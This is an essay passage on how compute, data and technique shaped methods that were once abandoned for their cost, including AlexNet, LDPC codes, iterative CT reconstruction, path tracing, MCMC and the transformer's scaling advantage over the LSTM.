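LeNet-5, the network for reading digits that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, took two to three days to train. They wrote that in 1989 a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed, and "was therefore not even considered". Few papers are this explicit about training time ruling out a method, and even here the shortage of data was also a reason.

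Smaller neural networks stayed in use. LeCun and colleagues report that a system built around LeNet-5 was reading millions of cheques a month for American banks. Researchers still moved to other methods, especially the support vector machine, which compares a new image with selected training examples and places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. A standard version needed about 14 million multiply-and-add steps to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. The amount of computation needed to run networks therefore can't explain the switch, though the difficulty of training them might.

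By 2000, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading meeting in the field, had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported this in their 2003 paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They thought research had slowed because people believed that training a network took "arcane black magic". They also suspected that some of the special tricks people used existed only because computers had been slow.

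Slow training also made the other objections hard to test. Many researchers believed that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights, but it was also possible that they could learn and needed far more training than anyone had given them. Finding out could take weeks or months of training a large deep network on an ordinary computer.

### A plain network on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, ran that test. They used plain networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer and nothing in the design reflects the fact that the input is an image. They trained them with ordinary backpropagation on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their computer had an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card for video games, which ran the training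 about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. They tried five networks:

| Hidden layers | Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. Without the graphics card, its training would have taken about six months.

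Cireşan and colleagues call their 0.35% error rate significantly better than the earlier records of 0.39% and 0.40%, but that claim is doubtful, because chance alone could shift a count of 35 errors by about six either way. It matters more that a plain network had caught up with specialised ones. The best comparable plain network before it, with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had an error rate of 0.70%.

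The training images had changed as well as the speed. Before every pass, the program distorted all of them slightly by rotating, stretching and slanting them, and by warping them in a way that imitates the unsteadiness of a writer's hand. The network was therefore rarely trained on the same image twice, which kept it from memorising the training set. The warping came from Simard and colleagues, whose plain network had an error of 1.6% without distortion and 0.7% with warping. Cireşan and colleagues then halved the error again with bigger, deeper networks, much longer training and a fresh set of distortions for each pass. Nobody trained the large networks without distorted images, so the share of the improvement that came from size and training time alone is unknown.

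The team used computing power to produce training data. Making each new set of 60,000 distorted images took 93 seconds on the main processor. Graphics cards had also become easier to program. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use one for non-graphics work had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language much like C.

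A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several plain networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

### AlexNet

Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy problem, and many vision researchers still doubted that neural networks could handle photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto give an example in the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet. Around 2012, they write, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

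AlexNet is a convolutional network, like LeNet-5. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image to detect the same pattern everywhere, so it needs far fewer parameters than a fully connected layer. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, a subset of the much larger ImageNet collection. The training made about 90 passes through the photographs and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards.

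In the 2012 ImageNet competition, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

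### Compute, data or technique?

Researchers in 1989 could not have trained AlexNet. Its training took around 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, about seven million times as many as LeCun's postal-code network needed. The workstation that trained LeCun's network in three days would have taken about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

But more computing power would not have been enough without more labelled photographs. Earlier collections mostly held tens of thousands of images, too few for a network with 60 million parameters. The 2017 reprint calls ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Its creators had paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the images by hand. Adding even more data helped further. A network first trained on all 15 million images had an error of 16.6% in the competition, compared with 18.2% for one without that training, though it also had one more layer. Geman and colleagues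 were therefore right that flexible networks needed far more examples, but wrong to dismiss fast hardware, because training a network on a million photographs also takes a great deal of computing.

On the 2010 competition's images, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had an error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published rival. They also measured how much some of their techniques contributed. Scaling down a unit's output when its neighbours were also active cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3, and averaging its answers over ten crops of each picture cut it by 1.3. Even if these effects add up, they account for less than a third of the gap.

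Other techniques mattered because they saved computing or got more out of the same data. AlexNet's units used the function max(0, x), whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so it doesn't shrink the training signal as the logistic function does. A small test network reached a given training error six times faster with this function than with an S-shaped one. Dropout switched off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example, which kept them from relying too heavily on one another. Without it, the network overfitted badly, meaning it memorised its training images instead of learning to recognise new ones. But dropout roughly doubled the training needed, so it was practical only for people with computing to spare.

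A 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network gives a rough idea of how much technique can improve a small network. The original method got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong. Modern techniques, including dropout and shifted copies of the images, cut that to 32 with no new images and nearly four times the training. Using the original method with seven times as many images gave 54 errors, and combining the modern techniques with the larger set gave 24. These figures come from a substitute set because the original images are lost. Researchers in 1989 could have had most of the combined improvement with about twelve days of computing instead of three, if they had known the techniques. A lack of known techniques held back small networks, while large ones such as AlexNet also needed computers and data that did not yet exist.

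### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

Two well-known essays draw different lessons from this history. One is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. He says researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. He gives the example of computer vision, where researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features before deep networks that learned their own features did much better.

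Hooker's essay puts more weight on which machines people had. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. By her account, most of the ingredients of deep learning existed decades before it caught on, and the delay was largely due to unsuitable hardware. Companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for them. Video games created a market for graphics cards, which turned out to be good at the arithmetic used in neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

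AlexNet's two graphics cards did about four million times as much arithmetic per second as LeCun's 1989 workstation. Using two cards accounts for a factor of 2, and using graphics cards instead of ordinary processors accounts for another factor of 40, if Cireşan and colleagues' figure applies here. The remaining factor of about 50,000 came from the general progress of chips over 23 years. By this rough estimate, most of the increase came from the steady fall in the cost of computing on which Sutton's argument depends.

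The lucky match with graphics cards mainly affected when neural networks became practical. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade. At that rate, ordinary processors would have matched the graphics card's 40-fold speedup in five to eight years. Cireşan and colleagues also note that special processor instructions could have made the ordinary version up to four times faster, so the card's advantage may have been smaller and the wait shorter. Hooker's explanation therefore fits a delay of several years much better than one of three decades. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

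Sutton's account is hard to reconcile with how much human knowledge the winning networks contained. Convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and the Toronto team chose it because such assumptions about images are mostly correct. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that remain, but it was an important one. Even the plain networks of 2010 were trained with some human knowledge, since Cireşan and colleagues rotated and slanted the digits 1 and 7 less than the others because the two look alike. ImageNet's millions of labels were human knowledge as well. Geman and colleagues had argued that learning complex tasks would be essentially impossible without carefully designed assumptions in the network, and AlexNet does not refute that argument.

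*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article on Sutton's essay, cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading vision conference that found "a strong adherence" to the essay's principles. The review describes what researchers came to do, and they might have done it because graphics cards made it easy, as Hooker would expect.

Hooker's argument is also open to the objection that hardware is not simply a matter of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available. In response to deep learning, Google and others now design chips around matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks.

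But this also makes it harder for other kinds of method to compete. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was meant to cope with rotated objects better than a convolutional network does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, which could crowd out other kinds of language model because the hardware suits them. Recurrent networks are also at a disadvantage because they process their input step by step. The price of a FLOP on a modern chip is in effect the price of a FLOP used for matrix multiplication, so it can fall a long way without making every old method affordable.

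## Where else have methods dropped for their cost come back?

Radio engineers, radiologists, film studios and statisticians have also gone back to methods that once needed too much computing. In each field, computers got faster, but somebody also had to improve the old method.

### Low-density parity-check codes

A receiver decodes Robert Gallager's codes, usually called LDPC codes, by revising its estimate of each bit until all the checks come out even. Suppose one check covers bits A, B and C, which must contain an even number of ones. The receiver gives B a 90% chance of being a 1 and C a 20% chance. A must be a 1 if exactly one of the other two is, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For longer checks, the formula is ½(1 − Π(1 − 2pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the chance that bit *i* is a 1 and the product runs over the other bits in the check. The receiver then multiplies the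 odds from this check by the odds from the radio signal and from A's other checks. If the signal alone gave A a 40% chance of being a 1, this check raises it to about 65%, and the receiver now reads A as a 1.

A code with 10,000 bits, each in three checks, has 30,000 links between bits and checks. Each round of decoding updates every link in both directions, so 50 rounds require 3 million updates, each taking several operations. A large computer of the early 1960s, running perhaps 100,000 operations a second, would have needed minutes to decode a block that a telephone modem could send in a few seconds.

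That explains the neglect in the 1960s and 1970s, but *Channel Coding*, a 2006 survey, says it is harder to explain why researchers kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s. By then engineers were using a lot of computation for small gains. The V.34 modem standard of 1994 included an optional code that took 16 times as much work to decode as the basic one and gained 0.45 decibels, equivalent to about a tenth of the signal power. Michael Tanner had pointed out in a 1981 paper that decoders like Gallager's would suit chips that do many calculations in parallel, but people largely forgot that paper too.

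Interest in Gallager's codes revived because of turbo codes, a rival design that also decodes by repeated revision, which Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented in 1993. Some experts assumed the three had made a mistake, until other laboratories confirmed the results. A turbo code needed about 30% less signal power than NASA's standard code and took about the same work to decode, so engineers already had enough computing power for this kind of decoding. Soon afterwards, David MacKay in Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. *Channel Coding* notes that the people who rediscovered them came from physics and computer science, not from coding research.

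The codes then improved mainly through better design, not better hardware. Gallager had put every bit in the same number of checks. Michael Luby and colleagues found that codes work better when some bits are in many checks and others in only a few. With this change, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that came within 0.04 decibels of Shannon's limit in simulation, so it needed only about 1% more power than the theoretical minimum. It used blocks of 10 million bits, which would cause far too much delay on a phone.

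By 2006 the standards for satellite television and high-speed Ethernet included LDPC codes, and Wi-Fi added them as an option in 2009. Mobile phones used turbo codes for 3G and 4G, but 5G switched to LDPC codes for data and a newer family, polar codes, for control signals. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) already called LDPC codes the most widely used method for this kind of error correction.

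### Iterative reconstruction in CT scanning

A CT scanner measures how much an X-ray beam weakens along many lines through the body, and a computer computes a picture of one slice from these measurements. Godfrey Hounsfield, who developed the first scanner at the British company EMI, treated the task as a set of simultaneous equations. He divided the slice into a grid of small squares, each with an unknown density, so that each measurement gave the sum of the densities along one line. One early version had 40,000 equations and 10,000 unknowns. Hounsfield recalled in *Computed Medical Imaging* (1979) that his first test machine, built on a lathe bed, needed nine days to take 28,000 measurements. A large computer then took about two hours to turn them into a picture.

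Hounsfield's computer solved the equations by iterative reconstruction. It began with a guess at the picture, added up the values in the squares along one line and compared the sum with the measurement. If the line crossed 100 squares and the sum was 5 units too low, it could add 0.05 to each square and go on to the next line. Each correction slightly changed the sums along lines it had already corrected, so the computer had to go through the lines repeatedly.

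EMI processed the first patients' data overnight on a mainframe, after bringing it from the hospital on tape. Hospitals could not work like that every day, and the small computers that fitted into a scanner were too slow for the method. EMI's Chris Lemay developed a form of filtered back projection, which goes through the data only once. It filters the measurements to sharpen them, then spreads each one back along its line and adds up the results. A small computer could produce a picture this way in 30 seconds.

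Accounts differ on whether early clinical CT used the iterative method. Willemink and Noël (2018), in *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*, write that a lack of computing power kept it out of clinical use. Szczykutowicz, Toia and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Deep Learning CT Reconstruction*, write that the first commercial scanner used it. Both say that it was soon replaced by filtered back projection, which remained the standard for decades. *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* attributes that dominance mainly to how little computing filtered back projection needed. It also gave good pictures in most circumstances, so for much of that time hospitals had little reason to want anything else.

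Iterative methods became more attractive once doctors and patients began to worry about radiation. With filtered back projection, noise is proportional to 1/√dose, so a quarter of the dose gives twice the noise. An iterative method can do better because it can account for how the noise arises and assume that neighbouring squares usually have similar densities. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first modern version, from Siemens. It was only loosely a return to Hounsfield's method, since it used a single back projection and then cleaned up the picture in repeated steps. GE's Veo, which the FDA cleared within the next two years, was much closer. It calculates what measurements its current picture would produce, compares them with the real ones, corrects the picture and repeats. The full method was still so slow that GE developed a faster, simpler alternative, which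 went on sale after the FDA cleared it in 2014.

Geyer, Schoepf and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art*, credit advances in computing power for making iterative methods practical in hospitals. Willemink and Noël also point to cheap graphics processors. They report dose reductions of 23% to 76% with no loss of image quality. The average dose fell from 2.6 to 1.4 millisieverts in a review of 24 studies of chest scans, and from 4.2 to 2.2 in ten studies of the heart's arteries. People receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources, so these reductions equal roughly six to ten months of natural radiation.

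Chests and arteries are easy cases because lungs are full of air and doctors inject a dye that makes arteries stand out. The dispute over image quality is mostly about the abdomen, where a liver tumour may look almost the same as the tissue around it. Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction*, recall that early tests on containers of water showed noise reductions of about 75%. When hospitals then made large dose cuts in routine abdominal scans, lesions became harder to detect. The 2022 review by Szczykutowicz and colleagues cites a study in which dose cuts of around 70% made radiologists less accurate at identifying liver tumours, whichever reconstruction method they used. It also cites a survey of the evidence that puts the safe limit for faint lesions at a dose reduction of about 25%. Radiologists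 also complained that the pictures looked "plastic" or "blotchy".

*Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data*, however, found that an iterative method made artificial lesions in a test object easier to detect at every dose, especially the lowest. Willemink and Noël also write that most studies of abdominal scans found that doses could be lowered without harming image quality. But test objects may make these methods look better than they are. The methods remove noise by smoothing areas that look uniform, and a test object is uniform apart from its lesions. A patient's abdomen has texture everywhere, and at low doses a faint edge is hard to tell from noise. The evidence for halving the dose is therefore good for chests and arteries but poor for faint tumours.

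Iterative reconstruction already has a successor, deep-learning reconstruction, in which manufacturers train a neural network on pairs of noisy and clean scans. As with Stockfish's NNUE, most of the computing goes into training, and the finished network needs no repeated passes through the data. The 2022 review calls this method the state of the art and says it avoids the plastic look, though two of the review's four authors work for scanner makers that sell it.

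### Path tracing

To find the colour of one pixel, a path tracer follows a line from the camera into the scene until it meets a surface. It calculates how much light reaches that point directly from the lamps, then picks a random new direction that suits the material and follows it to the next surface, and so on. James Kajiya introduced the method to computer graphics in 1986, together with the equation it solves:

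L_out = E + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω

Here L_out is the light leaving a point towards the camera, and E is any light the surface gives off. The integral adds up the light L_in arriving from every direction ω. In it, f describes how strongly the material reflects light from that direction towards the camera, and θ is the angle between the arriving light and the perpendicular to the surface. The arriving light has come from another surface, where the same equation applies, so the path has to continue.

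Each path gives one random sample of the pixel's colour. As with Brügmann's random games of Go, the error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, and a picture with too few samples looks grainy. Going from 16 paths per pixel to 256 takes 16 times the work and reduces the grain to a quarter. Christensen and Jarosz (2016), in *The Path to Path-Traced Movies*, put a 90-minute film at 130,000 frames of about two million pixels each. At 256 paths per pixel, the film needs about 67 trillion paths.

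For many years, film studios refused to use path tracing because its images were so noisy. Pixar made *Toy Story* (1995) with an algorithm called Reyes, which cuts surfaces into tiny polygons and draws the picture one tile at a time. Reyes loads each object only when it is needed, while a path tracer has to keep the whole scene in memory because a light path can go anywhere. But Reyes doesn't calculate how light bounces between surfaces, so artists had to imitate the effect by placing extra lights by hand.

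Blue Sky Studios used path tracing for the short film *Bunny* in 1998, and *Monster House* (2006) was the first full-length film made with it. *Monster House* has no motion blur, partly for style and partly because blur would have added noise. Pixar used path tracing for *Finding Dory* in 2016. *Path-Tracing in Production* (Fascione, Hanika and colleagues, 2017) reported that nearly all computer-generated and visual-effects films used it.

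Christensen and Jarosz say that path tracing isn't necessarily the fastest way to make a finished frame, and that most studios that switched to it had to invest heavily in more computing power. They think the savings in people's working time outweighed this cost. Artists no longer had to place the extra lamps, and a quick preview differs from the final frame only in its noise, so a studio can approve a preview and leave it running to produce the final frame. Christensen and Jarosz give no figures for the savings, and Christensen works at Pixar, which sells path-tracing software.

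Better algorithms were as important as faster machines. Choosing directions likely to carry a lot of light reduced noise by orders of magnitude. Because noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples, cutting it tenfold by computing alone would take a hundred times as much computing. Denoising programs then removed the remaining grain by averaging similar pixels. They avoid blurring edges by using information such as each pixel's distance from the camera and the direction its surface faces. Studios also needed computers with more memory and realistic models of skin, hair and other materials.

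A film studio can spend hours on one frame, but a video game that shows 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds. In 2018 Nvidia began selling graphics cards with circuits designed to find where a ray meets a surface, and in 2019 it released a path-traced version of the 1997 game *Quake II*. *Cyberpunk 2077* gained a path-traced mode in 2023. These games have time to trace only a few paths per pixel. With one path instead of 256, the error is 16 times as large, so the games depend on denoisers that combine samples from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

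### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Path tracing and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that changed statistics, both grew out of the random simulations that physicists ran while developing nuclear weapons. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues at Los Alamos wanted to average a property of a liquid over all the possible arrangements of its particles, weighting each arrangement by exp(−E/kT), where *E* is its energy, *T* the temperature and *k* a constant. There were too many arrangements to list, so their program repeatedly moved one particle slightly, at random. It kept every move that lowered the energy, and kept a move that raised the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). In the long run the program visits each arrangement in proportion to its weight, so a plain average over the visits gives the right answer. The sequence of arrangements is called a Markov chain because each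 step depends only on the current arrangement.

Metropolis's group ran their Markov chain Monte Carlo method on the MANIAC computer. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) reports that they used 16 rounds to warm up and 48 to 64 more for the results, which took four to five hours. Statisticians now routinely run thousands of rounds.

Bayesian statisticians have a similar problem. They give each possible set of values for the unknown quantities a probability, and multiply it by how well those values predict the data. To turn the products into probabilities, they must divide by the total over all possibilities. Comparing test scores in 50 schools, for example, involves 53 unknowns: the 50 school averages, the overall average, the spread between schools and the spread within schools. Trying ten values of each would take 10⁵³ combinations. MCMC avoids computing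 the total because it compares only two possibilities at a time, and the total cancels out of their ratio.

A version called the Gibbs sampler is especially convenient for a problem like this. It takes each unknown in turn and redraws it at random from the values that are plausible given all the others. In the schools example, this needs only simple formulas. Ten thousand rounds take 530,000 draws, which a desktop computer in 1990 could make in minutes.

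W. K. Hastings adapted the Metropolis method for statistics in 1970, but few statisticians took it up. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman introduced the Gibbs sampler to restore damaged images. Martin Tanner and Wing Wong used a closely related method on ordinary statistical problems in 1987. Most Bayesians still preferred cleverly chosen grids and other approximations. One group had reported success with these on problems with up to six unknowns. Some objected to random sampling altogether, and in 1987 Anthony O'Hagan published a paper called "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound". Then in 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed how easily the Gibbs sampler handled many standard models. BUGS, a program that let people use it without writing their own sampler, followed in 1991. Within a few years statisticians were applying MCMC to genetics, wildlife counts, medical studies and much else.

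Statisticians disagree about why this took 37 years. Robert and Casella attribute the gap partly to a lack of computing power, since earlier computers could not have handled most of the problems that people now solve with MCMC. Robert Kass argued in 1997 that MCMC became popular in the early 1990s simply because many researchers could then run it on their desktops. Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, reject this explanation. They point out that by 1987 research universities had workstations that staff could use practically for free, overnight if necessary, yet leading Bayesians were still working on other methods. In their view, the obstacle was that physicists' problems, with their many identical particles, looked nothing like statisticians' problems, and somebody had to discover that adding well-chosen extra variables to an ordinary model makes it easy to sample from.

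Tanner and Wong have a stake in this account, because their 1987 paper supplied much of the missing idea, but their evidence for the late 1980s is still good. The one paper they single out as using MCMC at a large Bayesian conference in 1987 was Stuart Geman's, about images, and nobody there seems to have seen a wider use for the method. But Geman said at the time that it was hard to find approaches that needed as much computation as his, so the amount of computation was still a drawback. Limited computing power probably explains most of the delay up to about 1980, and after that the missing idea mattered at least as much. Kass's argument fits how fast MCMC spread after 1990 better than it fits the long wait before.

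### How the four cases compare

Iterative CT comes closest to having been rejected mainly for its cost. EMI had it working but gave it up when it would not run on an affordable computer. Its benefits are also the most disputed of these cases. LDPC codes have the clearest measured gain, but they were neglected for longer than cost can explain. Path tracing and MCMC are widely used, but neither has a single figure comparing it with earlier methods, so on a strict reading both fail the last condition.

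| Condition | LDPC codes | Iterative CT | Path tracing | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early description | Yes, 1960 | Yes, around 1970 | Yes, 1986 | Yes, 1953 for physics and 1970 for statistics |
| Cost as main reason for neglect | **Partly:** yes in the 1960s and 1970s, unclear afterwards | Yes at first; later the rival was also good enough | Mostly: noise and memory use, but also studios' investment in Reyes | **Partly:** statisticians also lacked a way to apply it, and some distrusted random sampling |
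| Larger computing budgets | Yes | Yes, helped by graphics processors | Yes, and studios also spent more | Yes, through workstations and desktop computers |
| Real use | Satellite television, Wi-Fi, 5G | Routine scanning, often in simplified forms | Nearly all computer-generated films by 2017; some games | Standard in Bayesian statistics since the 1990s |
| Measured gain | Within 0.04 decibels of Shannon's limit, in simulation | About half the dose for chests and heart arteries; disputed for the abdomen | No common measure; studios report savings in working time | No common measure; far more unknowns than the six or so that earlier methods handled |

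## Why does a method lose on a small budget and win on a large one?

Full-width chess search and deep neural networks did worse than their rivals when computing was scarce and better once it was plentiful. This usually happens because the method starts out worse but improves faster with more compute.

### Two curves that cross

In many fields, a method's error falls roughly as a power of the compute, down to a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Suppose that two methods have the same floor. Above it, the first has an error of 10·C^(−0.05), where C is the number of operations, and the second has an error of 20·C^(−0.07). The second method has a handicap, the 20 in place of the 10, but its error falls faster because its exponent is larger. The crossover point is where the two errors are equal:

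10·C^(−0.05) = 20·C^(−0.07)

C^0.02 = 2

C = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵

Below about 10¹⁵ operations the first method gives better results, and above that the second does.

To find the compute-equivalent gain, give the first method a budget of C and suppose that the second reaches the same error with C/f. Solving 10·C^(−0.05) = 20·(C/f)^(−0.07) gives a gain of f = (C/2⁵⁰)^(2/7), which keeps growing with the budget:

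| Budget (operations) | Error of first method | Error of second method | Gain from the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2.51 | 2.89 | 0.13 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.26 | 1.10 | 7 |
| 10²¹ | 0.89 | 0.68 | 50 |

At 10¹² operations the gain is below 1, because the second method needs over seven times as much compute as the first. An engineer who compared them at that budget would find the second method 15% worse and might reasonably drop it.

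The differences in error are small beside gains of 7 and 50 because, with exponents this low, even a small reduction in error takes far more compute. The first method needs about a million times as much compute to halve its error, and the second about 20,000 times. The gain also depends on which method has the fixed budget. If the second method has 10¹⁸ operations, the first needs 15 times as many to match it, not 7. Christiano's plan for two chess matches, one on old hardware and one on new, allowed for this.

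Small changes in these numbers move the crossover a long way. If the handicap were 22 instead of 20, the crossover would rise more than a hundredfold, to about 10¹⁷. If the second exponent were 0.06, the crossover would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is more computation than anyone has used to train a model. Researchers who want to predict a crossover from tests on small budgets therefore have to measure both curves very precisely.

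### Other reasons for a crossover

A method can also lose on a small budget and win on a large one because it needs a fixed amount of computation to set up. Suppose an old method needs x operations for a job, and a new one needs 10¹⁵ operations to set up and then x/2. The new method needs fewer operations in total only when x is greater than 2 × 10¹⁵, and the old method never needs more than twice as many as the new one. AlphaZero's training was setup of this kind, and it made sense only for a program that would play a great many games.

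Some methods add overhead at every step, but this overhead matters less in a large system. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. A small model has to do the extra work of choosing sub-networks, but may have too little capacity for them to specialise.

Memory can be the obstacle instead. While a transformer writes text, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and each of its attention units, called heads, normally keeps its own set. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set. Training took about as long and the results were very slightly worse, but the part of the model that writes text needed 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. People were still slow to adopt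 it. Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that early tests mostly used small models, for which memory wasn't a major concern. The method became important when models outgrew the available memory.

Parallel hardware can also change which method wins, even when the number of operations stays the same. During training, a transformer can keep a large cluster busy, while a recurrent network leaves most of the processors idle because it reads one token at a time. The crossover point can therefore depend on whether the budget is measured in hours or in operations. For example, FlashAttention organises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. On the larger of two models that Sanderson and colleagues trained, it cut the training time from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the number of operations needed to reach a given error.

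Reinforcement learning may need a model to have a minimum level of ability before it works, since a model can't learn from its successes if it never has any. A model that solves one problem in ten will produce about ten successes in a hundred attempts, but one that solves one in a million will probably produce none. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, suggests that this is one reason training on problems with checkable answers works poorly on small models. It calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

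The gains are most extreme when two methods have different floors, meaning levels of error that more compute can't reduce. Brügmann's Go program relied on random games, and playing more of them could not remove the bias in its results. Beyond some playing strength, no amount of compute would have let it match a program with a search tree, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. A shortage of training data can also create such a floor.

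An advantage can also shrink as budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, reports that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best to remove nothing. A developer who tested filtering only on small models would keep a practice that harms large ones.

### Galactic algorithms

Some methods beat every other known method only on problems larger than anyone will ever have, so nobody uses them. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan coined the name "galactic algorithms" for them.

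Multiplication is an extreme example. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method whose step count grows only as n log n. It uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions, and in the published version the fast procedure is used only for numbers longer than 2^(1729¹²) bits. The observable universe has far too few atoms to write such a number down. Harvey and van der Hoeven hope refinements will make the method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

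Gallager's codes were effectively galactic in 1960, but later computers could reach their crossover. A budget that quadruples every year grows a million-fold in ten years, enough to get from 10¹⁹ operations to 10²⁵. Budgets will never grow enough to reach Harvey and van der Hoeven's crossover, so only a better version of their method could be useful.

### Transformers and LSTMs

Language models provide the most detailed measurements of a gain that grows with compute. In 2012 the best of them were small recurrent networks that struggled to form coherent sentences, according to MIT's computer science laboratory. Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models and estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut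 the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the inventions behind that number. It began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, researchers swap one part of a system for an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where in each layer the network rescales its internal values. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44 and a newer nonlinear function gave 1.17. Different schedules for reducing the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

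Gundlach and colleagues also found that combining changes gave smaller gains than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Four of the newer components together gave a 1.33-fold gain instead of 3.55-fold, and the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave 7.9-fold instead of 21.7-fold. They suggest that an old part may work worse among modern parts than it did in its original setting. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the four components gave a 2.7-fold gain when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Sanderson and colleagues found only a small shortfall when they combined three improvements. The separate gains on their smaller model multiply to 3.65-fold, and the measured combined gain was 3.48-fold.

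Three other kinds of progress were hard to test on such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

They then tested whether some of the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and fitted a curve for each architecture to the best results at each budget. The fitted loss was 1.9 plus 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 1.9 plus 86.2·C^(−0.093) for the transformer. As in the invented example, the method with the larger handicap improves faster. The curves would cross at about 10¹³ operations, but this is only a rough guess because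 it falls below the range used for the fit.

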